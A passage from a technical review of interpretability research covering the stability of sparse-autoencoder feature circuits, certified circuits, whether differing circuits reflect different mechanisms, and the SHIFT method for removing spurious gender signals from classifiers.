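These figures are based on the assumption that circuit features are no more stable than the rest of the dictionary, which is probably too pessimistic. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a random group of unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a random group of stable ones, even when the unstable group was four times as large. Features with large effects may therefore be more likely to recur. None of these three studies built circuits, so the overlap between feature circuits from retrained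 SAEs remains uncertain.

A new SAE may also capture the information in a feature without having a single matching feature. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fill a similar region of the activation space in every SAE. A feature from one SAE may correspond to a combination of features in another, and matching features one by one would count it as lost.

### Baselines and recurring nodes

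A researcher can test a new contrast fairly by splitting the prompts in half. The baseline is the overlap between the circuits that the original contrast gives on each half. The test is the overlap between the original contrast's circuit on the first half and the new contrast's circuit on the second. In both comparisons, the two circuits come from separate sets of prompts of the same size, which avoids the problem with the rewording results above. The resplit in *CircuitSteer* was a looser version of this baseline.

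Random circuits provide a lower limit for overlap, but only if the researcher draws them from a sensible set of candidates. Two random circuits of 100 features each, drawn from 10,000 candidates, share one feature on average, an overlap of about 0.5 percent. If the candidates include hundreds of thousands of features that are inactive on both prompts, the random overlap will be close to zero and almost any result will look impressive.

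Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across 100 or more bootstrap samples. They call the 0.8 threshold tentative, and their own bootstrap average was 0.56.

Besides measuring instability, researchers can keep the nodes that recur, as *Induction Meets Biology* did for neurons. Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same idea to dictionaries. They pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had more stable features.

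Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single SAE which features are stable. Their classifier used six statistics and ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87 percent of the time. The best single predictor was a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The researchers were surprised that features in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

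Keeping only recurring nodes can remove features that matter on just a few prompts, such as the "secretary" feature mentioned earlier. It also can't recover features that the contrast leaves unchanged, because every sample misses them.

### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns recurrence into a mathematical guarantee. The method runs the circuit search repeatedly, each time deleting each example from the dataset with probability p. It certifies that a component belongs in the circuit if the component appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and that it doesn't belong if it is absent from more than a share τ. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves the component out.

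The guarantee follows from how rarely a changed example can affect a search. If someone adds, removes or replaces r examples, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is pʳ. The changes can therefore lower the component's rate of inclusion by at most 1 − pʳ. A rate that starts above τ stays above one half if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5,

which gives the largest permitted number of changes,

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

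where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. With p = 0.99, it is 59, but a sample from 1,000 examples then contains only about ten of them. A stronger guarantee therefore requires the search to work with less data.

Anani and colleagues say that a certified decision stays the same after up to r changes, but the formula ensures only that a certified component still appears in more than half of the circuits. Its rate could therefore fall below τ, leaving it undecided. Because the method estimates the rates from a limited number of samples, the guarantee also holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

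The method works with any search that either includes or excludes each component. Anani and colleagues tested it on neurons in image models and on edges between whole components in GPT-2 small, but not on SAE features. For IOI and the year task, the certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than ordinary circuits, with the same or better accuracy.

The guarantee above covers up to 59 changes to one dataset. If each example is a pair of clean and contrast inputs, replacing the contrast in all 1,000 pairs counts as 1,000 changes. Using a new sentence pattern throughout the dataset would also exceed the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover retraining the SAE either, because that changes the components themselves.

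## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits with few edges in common can still compute the same thing. A model may have several routes to an answer, and a search for a small circuit often keeps only one of them. Overlap can also depend more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods to find circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task, and the circuits overlapped by only 23 percent. With integrated gradients alone, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent on average.

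### How a search chooses between two routes

Suppose two routes, A and B, both carry the subject's number to the verb, and the metric equals the stronger of their two signals, m = max(a, b). A pruning program like Conmy's removes a route if doing so lowers m by less than a threshold, here 0.2. It tries A first and then B.

| Prompts | a | b | Loss from removing A | Loss from then removing B | Circuit |
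|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 | B |
| Second sample | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 (so A stays) | 0 | A |

A tiny difference between the samples produces two circuits with no route in common. A researcher can check whether this matters by testing cross-condition transfer, which means running each circuit on the other sample. Here, either circuit is adequate for both samples. Route B alone gives 3.8 on the second sample, 93 percent of the model's 4.1, and route A alone gives the full 4.0 on the first.

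A gradient-based search can make the same kind of choice. The slope of max(a, b) is 1 with respect to the larger value and 0 with respect to the smaller, so the search attributes the whole effect to the stronger route. If b rose slightly above a, it would attribute the effect to B instead of A.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternatives by using learned masks to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2, with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the correct name on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent, about twice what chance would give. Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

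Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single mechanism for the task. But the two circuits aren't independent in the way A and B are. Removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained. The few edges they share may therefore be especially important.

Another experiment in the same study supports this. The 11 edges from one set of circuits were over 90 percent accurate by themselves, and three of them alone reached 86.7 percent. These three run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to an attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, so testing one edge at a time would have made all three look unnecessary. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 percent.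 If the three edges worked only as a chain, removing one would do as much damage as removing all of them, so they must also work through other parts of the model.

The order of the search also affects which circuit is found, as it does in the two-route example. Chen and colleagues ran Conmy's program several times and changed only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. With replacement values from contrast prompts, 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one run appeared in every run, compared with 302 of 6,951 when the replacement values were zeros.

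### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits change when the prompts change but the task stays the same. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model must predict the target. The contrast input replaces the repeated five words with random ones, which removes the clue to the answer. The rule for finding the target is the same for rare and common words.

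The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed all four. They drew three sets of prompts for each condition and ran Conmy's program on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits, made of edges between attention heads and MLP layers.

The circuits seemed to show that the models process rare words differently. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more on average than two from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them.

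The transfer tests suggest a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 to 97 percent accurate on the two more common bands. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, at 72 to 92 percent, probably because the circuits for common words were smaller and lacked some useful edges.

A circuit could transfer well just because of the edges it shares with other circuits. The researchers therefore started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. Edges that seemed specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones.

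The edges found in all five conditions weren't enough to match the full circuit's accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B they kept only 14 percent of it. But edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The two-route example suggests a reason. If three searches keep route A and two keep route B, neither route is in all five circuits, but route A is in three.

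The researchers also tested whether activations from different bands are interchangeable. They replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with the residual stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the second prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This worked best in the later layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The result therefore shows that the model represents the answer in the same way across bands, but it is weaker evidence that the model finds the answer in the same way.

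To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the correct answer was a word copied from the prompt or one from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling MLP layers damaged only the memorised answers, so these models had two separate mechanisms. The overlap between circuits was 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

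A smaller study of subject-verb agreement, with 75 more circuits, gave results similar to those from the copying task. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically reliable advantage on a circuit's own band, and that advantage was just 1.9 percentage points.

These results are good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words at the level of heads and MLP layers. The researchers didn't test features inside those components, and they list this as an open question. The model could still use different features for rare and common words within the same head.

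### Keeping whole nodes or single edges

The evaluation method can hide differences between circuits. In edge-level evaluation, only the circuit's own edges carry values from the clean input. In source-level evaluation, if a component has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, all its outgoing edges carry clean values. For example, if a head sends information to 50 later components and the circuit contains only one of those edges, the other 49 also carry clean values.

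In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, accuracy differed greatly between edge-level and source-level tests. For Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12 percent at the edge level and 97 percent at the source level, a difference of 85 points. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect when tested at the source level. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

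Marks and colleagues also keep whole nodes when they measure the faithfulness of feature circuits. They ablate the features outside the circuit but let those inside affect one another freely, even through connections that the edge threshold removed. A high score therefore supports their choice of features but not their choice of edges.

### Circuits from different analysis choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method of analysis and found less agreement. European Union law requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would document the same circuit. The study used GPT-2 small on the IOI task and combined six search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of contrast, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five samples of prompts. Because some ablations don't use a contrast prompt,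 this gave 15,840 distinct combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen circuits produced different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41 percent of the circuits, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28 percent, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

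Much of this disagreement came from size, because the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 edges. The combination of ablation and contrast accounted for 79 percent of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale). When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements, the rate of disagreement fell from 73 to 27 percent, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. Using the same metric throughout but letting size vary lowered it only to 59 percent, and using the same contrast lowered it only to 71 percent.

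Mahale also tested whether the circuits behave alike. Two circuits agree on a prompt if both choose the right name or both choose the wrong one. Since two unrelated circuits will often agree by chance, the study uses Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On average, circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of prompts. Given how often they were right, chance alone would produce about 59.7 percent agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale argues that kappa would have been much higher if the searches had found interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

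This evidence is weaker than it looks. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and these chose the right name about 51 percent of the time. Two circuits with near-chance accuracy won't agree much more often than chance, whatever mechanism the model uses. Kappa was also below 0.05 for circuits with 95 percent accuracy, so they made their few mistakes on different prompts. But those mistakes may reflect what each ablation damaged rather than different ways of finding the name.

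The same calculation weakens the argument that circuits share a mechanism because they agree on most prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits from the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 percent of prompts. Their average accuracy ranged from 88 to 96 percent, depending on the model, so circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79 to 92 percent. The transfer tests and the shared core are much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

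The two studies don't necessarily conflict. One changed the words and kept the analysis the same, while the other changed the ablation, the contrast and the metric, which partly define what the circuit has to explain. Circuits found by asking different questions may well behave differently. Mahale says the results don't show that circuits are no better than random ones or that random seeds are the problem, and that they provide no evidence about larger models.

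### One agreement circuit in several sentence patterns

Yao and colleagues found their agreement circuit in Pythia-1B with prompts such as "The guard near the doctors". To test whether the model uses the circuit in the same way in other sentence patterns, they took the circuit's values from one sentence and inserted them into another whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. They again measured sufficiency, which is 100 percent if inserting the values has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

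Values from another sentence with a prepositional phrase gave a sufficiency of 84 percent. Values from sentences with a relative clause, such as "The guard that liked the doctor", gave 95 to 97 percent. This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than overlap is, because the later parts of the model can use values from either pattern.

Values from short prompts such as "The guard" were an exception, with a sufficiency of only 53 to 59 percent in the longer patterns. Values from the longer patterns worked well in short prompts, with a sufficiency of 85 to 93 percent. One possible reason, as with the agreement templates in the previous section, is that the subject of a short prompt is also its last word.

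The circuit also did badly when an adverb followed the noun, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42 percent, compared with 81 to 88 percent after other changes, such as added adjectives or introductory phrases. The full model still strongly favored the correct verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, sentences with and without the adverb may share the part of the mechanism that carries the subject's number but use different neurons to choose the verb.

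### A shared core of features

There is also some feature-level evidence. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs from transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The graphs explain the scores of linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, rather than the model's next-word predictions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations.

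For each concept, the researchers compared the graphs from 100 prompts. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers conclude that the graphs share a core set of features but differ in the peripheral ones.

However, a random feature is an easy baseline to beat, and some of the core may reflect the choice of prompts. One of the most informative features for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but was about equally active on positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues think it detects the type of text instead. Li and Subramani's IOI experiment also gives reason for caution, since zeroing the features that most of their circuits shared left accuracy at 100 percent. Recurring features are better evidence for a shared mechanism if removing them damages the behaviour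 on many different prompts.

### The same components with different signals

Two circuits can also contain the same components but work differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what makes each attention head attend to a particular word. Their method splits the output of earlier components into separate directions, or signals. It then removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. The method needs only one prompt and no contrast.

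In GPT-2, the families of similar IOI circuits from the previous section depended on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on small changes in wording. The same heads received systematically different signals in different families. When the researchers gave the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Comparing whole heads would miss these differences.

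Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, so some of the differences between circuits may not matter for the answer. But other evidence supports their view that templates can engage different mechanisms. In the agreement study from the previous section, a circuit from one template made GPT-2 small favour the wrong verb form on another. Chen and colleagues also found that, without the three important edges, their search failed for IOI as a whole but succeeded for each name order separately, so the alternative routes may depend on the order.

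This is compatible with the results for rare and common words. Changing a word's frequency doesn't change its position or the copying rule, but changing the order of the names changes which position the model has to copy the answer from.

### How to interpret overlap and transfer

Whether two circuits count as one mechanism also depends on the level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a model's circuits from the interpretation of its computation and formally defines when two interpretations are equivalent. A practical test is enough for most comparisons.

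The researcher should first check that each circuit works on its own prompts, because one that fails there is unlikely to work elsewhere. The researcher should evaluate both circuits with the same metric and ablation, and test edges if the claim is about edges. The next comparison is between the two circuits' overlap and the overlap of circuits found on two samples of the same kind of prompt. Finally, the researcher runs each circuit on the other's prompts and compares its performance with that of the circuit found on those prompts.

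| Overlap compared with the baseline | Transfer | Conclusion the results support |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Works in both directions | No sign of separate mechanisms, although the shared components could carry different signals |
| Lower | Works in both directions | Redundant routes or an unstable search |
| Lower | Works in one direction | One circuit contains most of the other, or one kind of prompt needs an extra step |
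| Lower | Fails in both directions | Separate mechanisms, if both circuits explain the same difference in output |
| About the same | Fails in at least one direction | A few important differences, or shared components that carry different signals |

If transfer works in only one direction, comparing the circuits' sizes can help explain why. If the components are the same but transfer fails, swapping their values between prompts can show whether they carry the same information. The differing parts are also worth testing separately, by adding each circuit's own edges to the shared core. For feature circuits, the test should use the same nouns or leave out the word-specific early layers, as Marks and colleagues did.

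When the contrast changes, different circuits may still belong to the same mechanism. In the four-feature model, the circuits from "The teachers" and "The doctor" are parts of the same sum, though they fail each other's tests and so might look like separate mechanisms by the table. To find out whether the model has two ways of choosing a verb, a researcher should keep the kind of contrast fixed, such as singular against plural, and vary the sentences.

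## Using a circuit to remove an unintended signal

A feature circuit can be useful even if another search would have found a different one. Marks and colleagues used circuits to stop a classifier from relying on gender, with a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

Classifiers often learn an unintended signal that happens to predict the right answer in their training data. For instance, if the examples of each class come from a different source, a classifier can learn to recognise the source. Most remedies need labelled examples in which the intended and unintended signals disagree. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody has such examples or has noticed the unintended signal.

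### How SHIFT works

1. The researcher finds a circuit for the classifier's accuracy on its training data. The metric is m = −log C(y | x), where C(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y for the text x. A feature's effect is the change in m when it is set to zero.
2. A person looks at each feature in the circuit, using the texts on which it is most active and the words it makes more likely, and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
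3. The researcher sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If the edit has damaged the intended signal, the researcher can retrain the classifier on the same data.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but used only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

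The classifier averages Pythia-70M's residual stream after layer 4 over all the tokens in a biography and applies logistic regression to the average. Its circuit had 67 features, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers removed one feature because it responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature for words such as "RN" and "nurse". In total they removed 55 features and kept 12.

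The table gives percentages on the balanced set, including results for a similar classifier built on Gemma-2-2B. Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as "male" and "nurse" as "female". A perfect profession classifier would have a gender accuracy of 50. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
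|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
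| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

A little algebra shows what the edit changed. Let p be the profession accuracy on the kinds of people in the training data (male professors and female nurses), and q the accuracy on the other two groups. For those other groups, a correct answer about profession is a wrong answer about gender, so

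profession accuracy = (p + q) / 2

gender accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2.

Solving for p and q gives 99.3 and 24.5 percent for the original Pythia classifier, and 92.5 and 84.5 percent after SHIFT. SHIFT lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the familiar groups and raised it by 60 on the others. Retraining then raised accuracy to 95.1 and 91.1 percent, respectively.

Retraining didn't bring the bias back, even though gender still predicts profession perfectly in the training data. The researchers retrained only the final logistic regression, on activations from the edited model, and those activations lacked most of the gender information that the first classifier had used.

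The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set, and SHIFT with retraining nearly matches it. The skylines also use the balanced set, but only to choose what to remove. For Pythia, the feature skyline removes the 55 circuit features that contribute most to gender accuracy. It did no better than human judgement, but the two selections couldn't differ much because any two sets of 55 from the circuit's 67 features share at least 43. The neuron skyline did worse because the neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy also helped to identify the profession. Marks and colleagues also planned to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

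The concept bottleneck is a stronger competitor. It measures how similar a biography's representation is to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and gives the classifier only these similarities. On Gemma-2-2B it did much better than SHIFT without retraining and only somewhat worse than SHIFT with retraining. However, someone has to list the relevant concepts beforehand, while with SHIFT a person only has to recognise irrelevant ones.

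For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers removed 43 of 46 features, which lowered profession accuracy until they retrained the classifier. They also used the balanced set to choose the classifier's layer, picking layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst. This left the most room for improvement, so the size of the gain isn't typical of Gemma's layers.

### What replaces the minimal pair

The search needs no minimal pairs because it compares the model's output on each biography with its output on the same biography after a feature is set to zero. This matters for SHIFT's purpose because a researcher would have to suspect that gender was the problem before writing a minimal pair, for example by changing "she" to "he".

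The labelled data still provide a contrast, because the search averages effects over both professions. Suppose a feature is active in every biography and pushes the classifier towards "nurse". Setting it to zero might raise m by 0.3 on nurses' biographies and lower it by 0.3 on professors', so the average effect would be zero. Now suppose a feature for "she" is active only in the nurses' biographies. Setting it to zero might also raise m by 0.3 there and have no effect on the professors'. The average effect would be 0.15, which is above the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used. The circuit therefore tends to include features that distinguish the two groups, much as a circuit found with a singular-plural contrast tends to include features that distinguish the two prompts.

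The classifier also depends on the labels. If the researchers had used surgeons instead of professors, the classifier and its circuit would have been different, although Pythia-70M would have been the same. Which features are relevant depends on the task, so someone who wanted to predict gender would keep the features that Marks and colleagues removed. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently.

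### Deleting words instead of features

Later experiments suggest that Bias in Bios is too easy a test. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Pythia-70M experiment and removed features from different parts of the model. Removing features only from the embeddings, where the model has not yet processed any context, raised profession accuracy from 59 to 86 percent. Removing them from both the embeddings and the layers raised it to 88 percent.

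The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* gives a similar breakdown of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed:

| Features removed | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in the embeddings | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 elsewhere | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |

An embedding feature depends only on the token at its own position, so removing gender features there is much like deleting words. The researchers also tried deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a classifier on layer 1, without SAEs. It reached 93.7 percent accuracy, and 89.2 percent for the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. With the classifier at layer 4, as in the original experiment, word deletion gave only 86.5 percent. Someone without a balanced test set would have had no direct way to know that layer 1 was better.

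The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A reply to the post accepts that word deletion does as well here, but argues that the experiment still showed that SHIFT works as intended, though not that it is better than simpler methods. Retraining could have recovered the gender signal from whatever the edit left behind, and it didn't. If SHIFT succeeds here only because it amounts to deleting words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails.

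The results for Gemma-2-2B are evidence against that worry, because Marks and colleagues used no SAE on its embeddings, but the evidence is weak because features in early layers can also respond to individual words. SHIFT's clearest advantage is that it can reveal a signal nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing which words to delete. The Bias in Bios experiment didn't test this advantage, because the researchers had built the gender bias into the training data.

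### Automated versions

In their 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues also replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model received five texts on which a feature was active and five words the feature promoted, and scored how closely the feature related to each concept. The researchers adjusted its instructions using 60 examples they labelled by hand. Its agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. It tended to miss real connections between features and concepts.

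They then left the judge out and chose features using a second classifier, trained to predict the unintended signal directly. A feature's score was

score = (push on the classifier per unit of activation) × (average activation on one class − average activation on the other).

Here the contrast between groups is explicit, and a feature that is equally active in both classes scores zero. The results with and without the language model's judgement correlated at 0.81. Skipping the judgement uses far fewer resources, but the second classifier needs gender labels, which SHIFT was designed not to need.

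The unintended signal also varied with the model and the training settings. The Pythia-70M classifiers relied mostly on gender, but those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. The researchers therefore ran the Gemma test in reverse, removing profession features to improve the prediction of gender. With the best SAE, gender accuracy rose from 64 to 83 percent for professors and nurses, and from 69 to 94 percent for architects and journalists. When they trained the Gemma classifier with large batches, it barely used gender.

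Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the automated test into one of eight measures of SAE quality. It covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the unintended signal, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the unintended signal. The score is

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy).

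By this formula, the original Pythia-70M result would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The researchers tested over 200 SAEs, usually removing 20 features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features at the same time, did best on Gemma-2-2B. Most other types did worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. One likely reason is that a larger dictionary splits a concept such as gender into more features, so removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept in place. Matryoshka SAEs didn't have this advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. These scores measure how well a single dictionary separates two known concepts. They don't test the edges of a circuit or whether a person would recognise an unexpected signal.

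*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tested whether SAEs specialised for a subject area would help. The specialised SAEs gave a profession accuracy of 90.2 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 percent, compared with 88.5 and 76.0 percent for general ones. But the figures for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, while the specialised version used the balanced set to choose which features to remove. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra labels.

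### Larger models and edits during training

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compared two ways of choosing which features to remove from the larger Gemma-2-9B, either by their estimated effect on the output or by their correlation with a demographic group. Removing features with large effects reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to recognise names. But for stereotypes about education, removing such features increased the bias, and the correlation method worked better. A feature that affects a biased answer can still be the wrong one to remove, because the model may rely on a different bias without it.

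Other researchers remove features while a model is training, so that it doesn't learn to rely on them. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* reports that this led to the intended behaviour in 13 of 17 cases, significantly more often than removing random features did. The tasks involved gender bias and multiple-choice questions.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the directions for undesired concepts during training reduced these answers by a factor of ten, without changing the training data or hurting performance on the narrow task. This is a more demanding use than sorting biographies, but it requires only a list of directions to remove,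 not a circuit connecting them.

### Why a successful edit doesn't validate the graph

SHIFT doesn't use a circuit's edges either. The researcher chooses which features to remove from the model by looking through a list, so a circuit with the same features but different connections would lead to the same edit and accuracy.

A successful edit does not show that the list of removed features is unique. Removing either the 10 embedding features or the 45 others raised profession accuracy from about 62 percent to about 85, even though the two groups share no features. If a word like "she" activates an embedding feature, which then activates features in later layers, a researcher can interrupt the signal at several points. Two searches could return different parts of that chain and both lead to a useful edit.

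The circuit can also be incomplete. An edit can change the classifier's answers on the test biographies without removing all of the gender signal, and weaker gender features may remain below the threshold or in the SAE errors. The Gemma-2-2B result suggests that the circuit also left out a lot of information about professions. Only three of its 46 features survived the edit, but the retrained classifier reached 95 percent accuracy, probably by using information that the first classifier had mostly ignored. The original circuit described what the first classifier relied on after seeing only male professors and female nurses, which is much less than the model could represent about the two professions.
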